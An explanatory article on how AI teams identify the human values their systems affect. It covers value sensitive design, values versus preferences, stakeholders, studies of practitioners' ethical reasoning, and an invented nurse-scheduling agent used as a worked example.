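# How AI development teams identify the human values their systems affect

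## What does it mean for an AI system to affect a human value?

Value elicitation is any deliberate procedure for finding out which human values a technology affects, and for whom. A value is something that a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy, autonomy, fairness or dignity. An AI system affects a value when it makes that thing easier or harder for someone to have. For example, a chatbot that keeps its users' conversations for years affects their privacy, even if the development team never discussed privacy. Practitioners are the people in a position to notice such effects. The term covers anyone who helps build or sell an AI system, including engineers, designers, researchers and product managers.

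Concern with values in design is older than AI products. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that technologies are not neutral, and Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, treats this claim as the shared assumption of the approaches that followed. The best known of these is value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s. According to Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD*, it offers theory and methods for accounting for human values at every stage of a design.

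### Values, and what people confuse with them

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. An earlier list by Friedman and Peter Kahn, which they did not intend to be complete, contains twelve values: human welfare, ownership, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. IoF2020's *How do we explore ethical issues and values?* reprints the list for developers of farming technology. Its definitions are fairly specific. Autonomy, for instance, means being able to plan, decide and act in whatever way one thinks will serve one's goals.

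Van de Poel points out a difficulty in the VSD definition. Some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that does not make discrimination morally valuable. So "value" can mean what people do care about or what they have good reason to care about. The first meaning is the practical one for finding values, since a team cannot judge a concern it has not noticed. The team needs the second meaning when it decides which concerns to serve.

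Five other terms are close in meaning to "value". The table compares them, with examples from an imaginary app that stores people's medical data.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something a person or group considers important in life | Privacy |
| Preference | A choice among the options available in a given situation | A patient would rather show a friend her step count than her weight |
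| Norm | A shared rule or expectation about behaviour | Medical data may go to a person's doctor but not to her employer |
| Right | A claim that others have a duty to honour, often with the law behind it | A patient can demand to know how the company uses her data |
| Harm | Damage to somebody's interests | An employer learns of a diagnosis and withdraws a job offer |
| Product requirement | A checkable statement of what the system must do | The app deletes readings after 90 days |

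The categories overlap, even though a table separates them. Friedman and Kahn define privacy as a claim, an entitlement or a right, so it belongs in two rows. Calmness is also on their list of values, although hardly anyone would speak of a right to it. Harms are useful mainly as evidence of which values a system affects. An invasion of privacy points directly to the value it damages, but other effects are harder to connect to values. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a robot that provides companionship, a benefit that affects psychological welfare and perhaps also accountability, identity and moral personhood.

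Turning a value into a requirement takes more than one step. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* starts from autonomy, derives the norm that a system should not steer its users' decisions, and then arrives at a requirement engineers can build, such as a screen that always shows the available options. Engineers who agree on a value may still build different products if they understand it differently. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy and what each would mean for a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database that records those decisions. If privacy is contextual integrity, data should flow only where the customs of a setting allow, so the designers have to establish those customs first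 and build them in.

In AI work, values are most often confused with preferences. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) treats values as fairly stable principles and preferences as the choices people make in a particular context while pursuing those principles. But developers mostly train models on preferences, because people can express them by clicking or by picking the better of two answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. Annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and training then combined their judgements into a single reward signal that didn't separate deep moral commitments from passing tastes.

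*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains why people's values can't simply be recovered from a record of their choices. Choices may reflect values, but also impulse, social pressure or addiction. Someone who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. Asking people directly helps only if the questioner already has some idea what to ask about. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, the questioner has to know that it is revealing to ask about trade-offs between honesty and kindness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reaches the milder conclusion, which seems about right, that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but a poor substitute for them.

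### Whose values

VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use or operate the system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. Teams overlook indirect stakeholders more easily because they do not show up in usage data or file support tickets. Friedman and colleagues mention a phone app for public transport passengers, where this kind of analysis showed that bus drivers were important indirect stakeholders.

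Direct and indirect stakeholders are roles, and one person can have both. A planner who runs UrbanSim, a computer simulation of land use and transport, at work is a direct stakeholder. If she also lives in the region, she is an indirect stakeholder too, because the roads and railways that result from the plans will affect her. Similarly, a parent who tracks a teenager with a safety app is a direct stakeholder, and the parent of that teenager's friend may be an indirect one, because the app may affect her child even though she never installed it.

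Values can also be distinguished by where they come from. Designer values are the personal and professional values of the people building the system. Explicitly supported values are the ones a project has agreed to serve, and can later be used as criteria for judging the result. Stakeholder values belong to the people the system affects, who may well disagree among themselves. UrbanSim again shows why this distinction is useful. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed itself to representativeness, which meant treating environmental concerns and others, such as economic development, even-handedly. The stakeholders held strong and conflicting views on these issues. The team added periodic design reviews to check that the software was serving the project's stated values.

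A commercial AI team may have no public commitment like UrbanSim's. The nearest equivalent is probably a published document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Without an agreed statement of this kind, it is hard to tell the designers' own values from the product's.

### How technical choices favour some values

The evidence indicates that engineering decisions can affect values even when people use AI systems in the same way. This counts against applying to AI systems the view, held by some philosophers, that a tool is neutral and only its use can be good or bad.

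Training data is the clearest case. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one base model, Llama-3-3B, separately on two popular public datasets (fine-tuning means training a model further on example answers). WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks that teach a model to follow instructions. They then asked each version questions about immigration and had another model sort the answers into support, neutral and oppose. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, probably because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral answers. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. A stance on immigration is narrower than a value in the VSD sense, but an engineer who chose between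 these datasets for their general usefulness would also have chosen a stance, probably without knowing it.

Training can also amplify an imbalance in the data: if one group supplies 70% of the examples, the model sides with it more than 70% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets from survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the examples from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They scored each model by the fraction of its answers that matched the first group, counting only questions on which it matched either group. Models that answered directly amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. It depended more on the training method than on which model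 the researchers used, so even a choice that looks purely technical affected whose opinions the model reproduced.

A system can also affect values through its objective, the quantity it is built to maximise or minimise. Edelman and colleagues trace how a user's wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement metrics inside a recommender system, then into daily active users for the company and finally into quarterly revenue. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured one step of that chain and found that the news feeds young adults arranged for themselves differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds did. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that changing the objective to rank tweets by what users said they wanted could reduce emotionally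 charged, divisive material, but might also show people more of what they already agreed with. That experiment had only about twenty tweets per user to rearrange, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to a whole platform.

An AI system's defaults determine what it does for users who give no instructions. Gebreegziabher and colleagues sent four web-browsing agents to copies of shopping and travel sites, some with a value or preference to follow and some with none. The agents without guidance tended towards thrift and conformity, buying cheap items and trusting high ratings. All the milk and headphones they picked came from the cheapest 40% available. These were only 55 runs, and stronger models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the particular lean may have changed. But any lean favors users who already share it. With this one, a shopper who cares about durability or local business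 has to say so, while a thrifty shopper doesn't need to.

Privacy settings work the same way. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of six leading AI developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out. When Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025, it went from deleting chats after 30 days to keeping them for five years for users who did not opt out, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026).

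Logging can support one value while undermining another. The browsing agents in the experiment by Gebreegziabher and colleagues left a record of every reasoning step and action, with screenshots. The researchers could therefore see that an agent sometimes named a value in its reasoning and then bought whatever had a discount badge. Such a record supports accountability in Friedman and Kahn's sense, the ability to trace an action to whoever took it. In a public product, the same record would also contain whatever was on the customer's screen. King and colleagues warn of the security risks when companies keep chat data indefinitely.

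### An invented example: the nurse-scheduling agent

An AI agent that draws up nurses' shifts in a hospital can serve as an example. The agent and the hospital are invented, but the parts are realistic. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) reports that head nurses on six wards of the Japanese hospital have been trying out software that generates the schedules they used to make by hand. *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (2025) describes a system in which a language model helps predict when clinicians are available and an optimiser then assigns the shifts. *MAPLE* (2026) includes a test in which a planner has to build a week's roster for 38 nurses and revise it as requests come in.

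The invented agent schedules a ward of 32 nurses, four weeks at a time. Nurses write to it in ordinary language through a phone app, for example to ask for a Friday off because a parent has a hospital appointment. It uses these requests, past rosters, skill levels and absence records to draft a schedule, which the head nurse can change and must approve. After that, it handles same-day gaps on its own. When somebody calls in sick, the agent chooses an off-duty nurse, asks her by message to come in, and updates the roster if she accepts.

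Some rules it may not break: minimum staffing for each shift, the right mix of skills, legal rest periods and contracted hours. Within those limits it minimises four penalties in a fixed order:

1. shifts with fewer nurses than the ward would like;
2. the cost of overtime and agency staff;
3. requests that it turns down;
4. an uneven spread of nights and weekends.

The order is strict, so the agent uses a lower item only to choose between schedules that tie on everything above it. Shortfalls on the first item are squared, so one shift that is two nurses short is as bad as four shifts that are each one nurse short. The Yamanashi software also uses a strict order and squared shortfalls, but each ward has its own order of priorities, and the software usually treats a nurse's shift request as a rule to obey, while the invented agent only weighs it.

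The agent logs each request with the reason the nurse gave, each message it sends, how long the nurse took to reply, and every extra shift she declined. A nurse who does not object to a draft within 48 hours counts as having accepted it.

The nurses and the head nurse use the agent every day. The hospital's staffing office uses it to set the order of the penalties and read the monthly cost reports. Patients and the nurses' families never see it. A software company built the agent and sells it to hospitals. Its team is six engineers, a designer and a product manager, none of whom has worked on a ward.

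## How do practitioners reason when a decision involves values?

Researchers have studied practitioners' values mainly by asking them either to say which values on a list matter most or to talk through what they would do in a difficult case. Practitioners readily choose fairness or privacy from a list, but those explaining a decision often mention neither and talk instead about the law, the customer or the system's safeguards.

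### What a ranking can show

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed three US groups: 743 people who matched the census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI models) and 175 AI practitioners. After excluding anyone who failed more than one attention check, they had 516, 607 and 140 respondents, respectively.

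Participants saw twelve values, most of them from published AI ethics guidelines: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, dignity, solidarity, inclusiveness, sustainability and social good. They picked the five they considered most important for AI systems in general. Then they rated some of the values in particular settings, such as a clinic that uses AI to predict disease or a streaming company that recommends films. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

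In the public sample, 76% of people chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. But in particular settings, practitioners rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. This difference hints that we can't learn much about people's decisions from the values they pick from a list.

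The makeup of the practitioner sample explains part of the gap. Women and Black respondents tended to rate the values higher, and the practitioner sample had fewer of both, which Jakesch and colleagues estimate accounts for about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to call themselves liberal, which accounts for about 27% of their different view of fairness. Most of the gap remains unexplained. It may also partly reflect recruitment, since 156 of the 175 practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter.

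Later surveys have not settled how practitioners rank their priorities. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found four that compared priorities. Privacy consistently came first, but two of the surveys placed fairness and transparency fairly high, while the other two placed them below concerns such as reliability and safety. The reviewers attribute this disagreement to differences in samples and settings. If they are right, one group's ranking is a poor guide to another team's priorities.

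A more basic problem is that the conflict questions Jakesch and colleagues used don't show how respondents reason. In one, developers find that more accurate predictions may require more sensitive data. The question labels one side "performance" and the other "privacy", and asks which should win. Respondents don't have to notice that privacy is at stake, work out whose privacy it is, or look for a way to get the accuracy with less data, as they might have to at work, where nobody labels the values for them. Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. An engineer who chooses privacy because she fears a fine will change her mind if the fine goes away, while a colleague who thinks patients should control their own records will not. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how people understood the values or which others they would have added, and they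 recommend interviews for that purpose.

### Three ways of reasoning about AI agents

Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, tried to find the reasoning behind such rankings. They interviewed 11 people involved in developing, marketing or selling AI agents, including software engineers, product managers, an applied scientist and a designer. Each interview lasted 30 minutes and covered three dilemmas with ten parts in all. The dilemmas were about a sales agent that uses aggressive but legal tactics, an agent that assigns jobs to workers, and a purchasing agent that favours low-emission suppliers even though this costs the customer time and money. Each dilemma became harder from part to part, and the interviewer asked participants to explain each answer.

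Most participants very rarely reasoned with the twelve values from the earlier survey, although the researchers had expected them to. Each interview had even begun with a scripted explanation that the scenarios were about ethics and touched on twelve values. Many participants answered in terms of legal standards, company policy or normal business practice, though the scenarios required no legal knowledge.

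Roberts and Zarrin therefore sorted the answers into three "frameworks", or ways a person interprets a situation, reasons about it and justifies a choice.

Practitioners who use customer-centric reasoning emphasise legality, business results and the customer's freedom to decide. They often treat an AI system as a neutral tool and hold whoever uses it responsible. One software engineer compared an agent to Microsoft's note-taking program: "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" The comparison is weak for a system whose training data and defaults favour some outcomes before any customer uses it.

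Practitioners who use design-centric reasoning look for technical safeguards, transparency and human oversight. One software engineer was happy for an agent to make suggestions and supply evidence, but insisted that "it needs to be a human being that makes the final decision".

In ethics-centric reasoning, practitioners appeal openly to moral responsibility or the good of society, and argue for doing more than law or company policy requires. One product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

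Most participants had a dominant framework, and hardly anyone combined all three. The product manager just quoted gave ethics-centric answers in eight of the ten parts. When people switched frameworks, they usually returned to their dominant one. Another product manager, who mostly reasoned from the customer's point of view, made a moral argument about the sales agent, but only because it agreed with the long-term interests of the customer and the company.

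Technical staff leaned towards design-centric reasoning, while some product and project staff focused on customers and others on ethics. This pattern means little in a sample of 11 people, and it had clear exceptions. The engineer who brought up OneNote was customer-centric, and one product manager was consistently design-centric.

The sorting of answers into frameworks is also uncertain. Roberts and Zarrin admit that some answers could fit more than one category, and they recommend that later studies check whether independent readers agree. They describe one engineering manager as consistently customer-centric, but they also illustrate design-centric reasoning with the same manager's comment about needing an agent that can detect when its own strategy is bad. Other interview studies support their finding that practitioners seldom appeal to named values, which makes it easier to believe than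 their claim that there are three frameworks and that each person mostly keeps to one. The evidence for that claim so far comes from these 11 people.

### A scheduling dilemma

The dilemma about assigning jobs shows how much the framework can matter. An agent gives field jobs to workers according to their past performance, location and availability. In the first part, tests show that some workers get more jobs than others, and the difference may grow over time because the agent learns from its own assignments. An engineer suggests a change that would prevent this but make the scheduling less efficient. In the second part, many customers are using the agent's recommendations to set performance measures, which affect bonuses, promotions and even dismissals. In the third part, the agent favors people who will work overtime and irregular hours, so men, younger workers and people without children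 get more jobs. Finally, some of the workers go to the press and allege discrimination, although the agent had passed every required review.

Applying the definitions of the three frameworks gives roughly the following answers.

A customer-centric product manager would probably keep the efficient version, tell customers about the pattern and offer the engineer's change as an optional setting. The second part, in which the agent's assignments begin to affect workers' pay and jobs, would change little for this manager, who would see staff evaluation as the customer's business. The third part would matter much more because discrimination may be illegal, and the fourth because it threatens the company's reputation. The manager's concern therefore grows with the risk to the company, although the workers were already much worse off in the second part.

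A design-centric engineer would see a feedback loop in the first part and want to fix or at least monitor it. When the recommendations begin to affect pay, she would require a manager to review them, and perhaps state in the documentation that the agent is not suitable for appraisals. She would respond to the third part with bias tests and different inputs, and to the fourth by asking why the reviews missed the problem. These measures are useful, and the other two frameworks do not readily produce them. But to test for bias, somebody has to decide whether a fair agent gives everyone the same number of jobs, gives equally available people the same chance, or does something else.

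An ethics-centric colleague would ask about fairness in the first part and might accept the loss of efficiency at that point. An applied scientist in the study, evidently talking about the third part, said that a correlation with gender, parental status or age "shows that it is unfair". That conclusion is a bit quick, because some workers may volunteer for late hours because they need the money, and they could reasonably object to a correction that takes jobs away from them. So practitioners who reason in moral terms still need to find out what the workers want.

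The nurse-scheduling agent could have the same problem when it fills same-day gaps. If its developers let it prefer nurses who usually say yes, nurses with small children would get fewer requests. Some would be relieved, and others would miss the overtime pay. If a head nurse consulted the agent's log of declined shifts before an appraisal, the second part of the dilemma would arise even though no one at the software company had decided that it should.

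### Leaving the decision to somebody else

In *From Values to Frameworks*, the interviewer pressed each person for a decision. When researchers ask more open questions, practitioners often say that the decision belongs to other people.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, with 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They asked whether participants saw trade-offs between the goals or values in their field, particularly the ones they supported. Most found this difficult, and some denied that there were any trade-offs. One argued that ethics and profit do not conflict, because nobody will pay for a model they can't trust. Those who did see trade-offs consistently expected other people or institutions to make them. A participant in a senior AI policy position described the job as telling others that they had competing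 goals and would have to choose between them. Another thought companies would recruit people from outside the field to handle trade-offs.

At least one participant was a clear exception. He blocked his company's chance to automate a university's scholarship decisions for a government. These conversations also took place before today's agents existed, and Anthis and colleagues asked about AI in general. People may well be vaguer about "the field" than about a product they are working on.

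Earlier research found that engineers saw product managers as the people they had to convince before a team would act on an ethical concern. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs about their use of generative AI. The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as "gatekeepers" with independent authority over ethical questions. Some, usually in large organisations, assumed that another team had already dealt with such questions. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. In the survey, 77% reported that it was unclear what responsibility looks like.

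People with a strong moral purpose also leave ethical decisions to others. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. A developer said that the ethical questions belonged to whoever applies the technology, since its creator can't know how people will use it. An investigator, at the other end of the process, said that the courts should decide after several rounds of validation.

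If an engineer leaves a question to the product manager, the product manager to a review team and the review team to the customer, nobody may ever answer it. How companies divide up and reward work probably explains much of this. But handing a decision on is not always a mistake. Six engineers who have never worked on a ward should not settle by themselves how a hospital treats its nurses. Handing a decision on becomes a problem when the people who receive it don't know they have a decision to make. The hospital's staffing office can reorder the scheduling agent's four penalties, but it can't reconsider the choice to square staff shortfalls, because it doesn't know that anyone made that choice.

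### A failure to consider values, or values under other names?

Some interviews suggest that practitioners who talk about law, customers or safeguards may not be thinking about values at all. One investigator told Do-Ngoc and Carmel, "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have" (the GDPR is the European Union's data protection law). Another, who combined visa records, travel histories and financial data to find signs of trafficking, had almost nothing to say when asked whether such indicators could lead to racial profiling. On this reading, the law or the customer's wishes replace moral thought, and practitioners stop reasoning where neither gives guidance.

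The more charitable reading is that these practitioners are considering values but using the vocabulary of their jobs. Privacy law exists because people value privacy, and Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners often traced their familiarity with privacy to the GDPR. Letting customers decide respects their autonomy, and human review serves safety and accountability. Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that customer-centric and design-centric answers may have ethical arguments behind them.

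Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026), in *Charting the Moral Universe*, show how much such translation can uncover. They interviewed 20 experts in data visualisation and found 68 values, counting remarks that implied a value as well as those that named one. For example, they counted it as honesty when a designer wanted to check that the data supported the intended message before drawing a chart. However, they had picked many of the experts for their work on ethics, and they asked about ethics directly. Their definition of a value was also wide enough to include "effortless" and "memorable", so a patient analyst could use it to find a value behind almost any reason, including a wish for more revenue. Being able to translate a reason into a value therefore doesn't show that the speaker had that value in mind.

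A better test is what people do when the law or the customer no longer protects the value. The anti-trafficking interviews contain several such cases. In some the team still protected the value, and in others it didn't. One team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. The frontline staff who would use the tool were in favour, but the team decided against it because there was "too much risk of harm" to the workers. The team used the language of risk management, but its decision put the workers' safety ahead of what the tool's users wanted.

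Another participant worked on a platform that sorts companies' supply chains into low, medium and high risk. Here the risk is mainly to the company, from investors, regulators and bad publicity. Another interviewee pointed out that a company can lower that risk by avoiding a suspicious supplier, which does little for the supplier's workers. Both projects used the word "risk" to stand for something of value, but they differed in who was at risk.

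The investigator whose only privacy concern was the GDPR also had a moral view, and thought that stopping exploitation was important enough to override privacy. A colleague in the field who builds tools for police and border agencies had the same aim but was unwilling to identify individuals, and accepted that investigators would find out less as a result. Their disagreement is moral, even though the investigator described privacy almost entirely in terms of compliance.

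Both readings depend on what people tell interviewers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Practitioners may weigh values without saying so, or talk about them more than they act on them.

Still, the evidence favours a version of the charitable reading. Legal, customer and safety reasoning does take values into account, but often only for some of the people affected. In the scheduling dilemma, "customer autonomy" means the autonomy of the company that buys the agent. An engineer who says that the hospital should decide how to use its scheduling agent is defending the hospital's autonomy, but the more freedom the hospital has to configure the agent and use its output, the less control the nurses may have over their own hours.

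## Why is reasoning about values unfamiliar to engineers and product staff?

Researchers have looked for the cause in engineers' education, their professional habits, how they see their role, and the companies that employ them. The cause matters because a company can train engineers who lack the skill to reason about values, but training will mostly frustrate those who have the skill and no power to act on what they notice.

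Reasoning about values is also less unfamiliar than it used to be. In studies from 2019 to 2022, Deng and colleagues often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, practitioners can usually explain why these issues matter. One researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But awareness here only means knowing that an issue exists and that the organisation considers it relevant. Knowing what to do about it is much less common.

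### What engineers learn at university

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech examined whether concern for public welfare changed over time among more than 300 students who began engineering degrees at four US universities in 2003. The universities were a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and a college that teaches only engineering, according to NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014). The students answered a survey every spring and once more 18 months after graduating. They rated how much it mattered to them to meet their ethical duties as professionals, to know what technology does to people and how people use machines, and to pursue social aims such as helping those in need.

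The engineering students' concern for public welfare fell significantly during their degrees and did not recover among those who went into engineering jobs. Students also thought their programmes treated ethics, policy and writing as less central than mathematics and science. Cech calls this a "culture of disengagement", in which students learn that anything non-technical is irrelevant to solving the problem. In *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), Cech says engineering courses leave little time to discuss questions such as whether to make a computer faster and more expensive, or simpler and affordable for more customers.

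The subject students take probably has something to do with their fall in concern. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by the education researcher Juan Garibay, which found that students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics came to see working for social change as less important to their careers than other students did. A sample of engineering students alone can't show that the subject matters, because concern might fall among students of any subject.

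Students' beliefs hardly differed between the four universities, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. According to *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, a summary of Cech's article, the universities did differ in how strongly they emphasised social and ethical issues, and two had adopted innovative teaching. Either the extra emphasis was too weak to have an effect, or students were learning what engineers care about outside their courses.

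Cech also measured concern, but someone can care a great deal about public welfare without knowing how to work out whom a system affects. In a study in the National Science Foundation's research archive, researchers interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering about AI. Most were deeply worried about its ethical and public welfare effects, but the majority felt unprepared to handle such problems at work. They said their courses often left the subject out or treated it as a "soft skill".

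### Practice with some trade-offs but not others

Many engineers are very good at reasoning about trade-offs. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 50 ethics workshops with teams at Google. It reports that engineers are used to criticising one another's work and to trading off values such as simplicity, efficiency, scalability and elegance. The same teams are less sure how to discuss social and ethical values productively, or how to get from that discussion to a decision.

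Skill at weighing technical trade-offs doesn't carry over to values, probably partly because technical trade-offs come with shared measures and quick feedback. Suppose the team behind the nurse-scheduling agent wants to add a rule that limits consecutive night shifts. An engineer can measure how much longer the optimiser takes to find a schedule, and if the code becomes hard to maintain, the team itself will suffer. There is no comparable test of how much it matters to a nurse that the agent stores her reasons for requesting a day off. If the team gets that wrong, she suffers the consequences, and the team may never hear about it.

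Lange and colleagues describe other obstacles. Engineers who want to raise an ethical point worry that the discussion will never end, that colleagues will use the same words to mean different things, and that nobody will know how to turn the result into a technical choice. Teams may also show "pluralistic ignorance", in which people keep following a norm they no longer privately support. Several members of a team might each want to talk about the nurses' privacy but stay silent because they assume the others would think it a waste of time.

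All this is plausible, but the evidence for it is the experience of the people who ran the workshops. They say they are making a conceptual case, not measuring an effect. They also have an interest in finding a gap that their workshops could fill.

Machine learning research shows a similar pattern. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and colleagues labelled sentences from 100 highly cited papers with the values they expressed. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), names accuracy and efficiency among the dominant values. Birhane argues that these values are not politically neutral, although they may seem purely technical.

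*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Two of the ten values it looked for were social. One covered fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, and the other covered implications for society. AI fields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. The researchers detected values with word lists, which scored between 0.71 and 0.88 against human labels (1 is perfect), so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single classification.

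Researchers write abstracts partly to promote their papers, so they may care about things they leave out. But what they choose to promote shows what their readers reward. A young engineer who reads hundreds of these papers learns that better performance is a good reason for a design choice, and sees far fewer researchers defend a choice because it protects someone's dignity.

### Whose job is it?

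The most direct evidence that engineers seldom raise ethical issues unprompted comes from outside AI. Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics as a rare bird*, spent three months observing a university laboratory of about 70 people who worked mainly on materials and mechanical engineering. A researcher visited daily in the first week and about weekly after that, and recorded 19 activities, from chance conversations to seminars. The laboratory seemed a good place to hear ethical issues raised, because people discussed their work constantly and passers-by would join in.

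In a study by Lee and colleagues, the researcher never heard anyone raise an ethical issue. One team was developing a device that would exchange signals with the nervous system and would have to be tested on people. Its members talked a lot about how to explain the device to doctors, but not about the test subjects or what patients would have to pay. After a presentation on gene editing, the audience asked many questions, mostly about the technology and its applications, but none about its possible misuse. The study's title comes from its comparison of ethical discussion to a rare, shy bird.

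To prompt reasoning about values, Lee and colleagues held short interviews with 15 people, asking what they were doing, why, how else they could do it and who might be affected. They report that none of the engineers mentioned ethical considerations or broad social impacts. This slightly overstates the result, since one interviewee said that ethical limits on implanting devices in the body left few alternatives. Still, only one person brought up ethics at any length, and he was a business associate helping to set up a company.

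A group discussion went better, with six leading members of the laboratory talking about ethics for an hour as seriously as they would have discussed a technical problem. But they argued that engineers could not be responsible for a product's consequences, because engineers work to a set of metrics and receive only the information they need for their own part, while managers see the whole project and make the final decision. Lee and colleagues conclude that the engineers missed occasions to discuss ethics because they did not see it as part of their everyday work, not because they were indifferent to it.

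*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) later summarised the study as showing that engineers pass ethical concerns to "managers or legal systems". The discussion supports only the part about managers. The legal system appears in a survey statement that the researchers wrote themselves.

We can't infer from one university laboratory how often AI product teams discuss ethics, and a weekly visitor could easily miss private conversations. But research suggests that the argument about missing information is also common in software. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) cites work by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus on the AI supply chain, the series of teams and companies that each build one part of a system. Software engineers told Widder and Nafus that the ethical implications of their work were many steps away. Related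 research found that engineers were typically concerned about how people would use the technology, over which they had little influence, and less often about its design.

The division between design and use can be misleading, though. Suppose an engineer on the scheduling team stores how long each nurse takes to reply, to set when the agent stops waiting and asks somebody else. A head nurse may later decide to read slow replies as a lack of commitment, but she can do so only if the engineer chose to keep the times.

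### What companies reward

Some practitioners see the problem but can do little about it. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 people at ten organisations, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff, who had to ship AI products while upholding their organisations' standards for responsible AI. Both top-down and bottom-up structures burdened particular roles in ways that kept people from upholding responsible AI values, and conflicts between values made this worse. The interviewees found ways around some of these obstacles. Varanasi and Goyal identified ten "value levers", activities that get colleagues talking about values.

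A recruitment agency had selected these people because they already thought about such values at work. The interviews therefore show that people with this awareness still face the obstacles, but not how common it is among ordinary engineers.

Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Evaluators often have to fit into a product team's schedule, which leaves them too little time to examine fairness or privacy properly. Leaders often resist such work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners avoid it and choose projects with better resources. These problems are worse at start-ups than at large companies, because start-ups are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

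In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) argue that the usual explanation is wrong. They interviewed AI and software engineers in start-ups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. All of the engineers had ethical concerns, whatever their experience or speciality, but these concerns didn't shape what their organisations did. One participant thought all the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised".

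The researchers identify five causes:

- engineers work far from the people who use the product;
- companies leave ethics to tools and checklists;
- leaders reward speed over rigour;
- commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time;
- engineers have to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

Vlasceanu and colleagues' conclusion that more ethics training "will not fix this" is too strong, given the last cause on their list. If engineers have to make judgements they were never trained to make, training should help with at least that part of the problem, even if it can't change what leaders reward.

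### How law supplies questions that staff can answer

Companies do regularly ask their staff one kind of question about values, which is whether a product complies with the law. Ahmad, Dutta and colleagues (2026) took the title of their paper on compliance from the remark "We're Not Doing Ethical AI, We're Doing Legal AI". Legal questions are attractive partly because they are more specific than a question like "What values does this system affect?"

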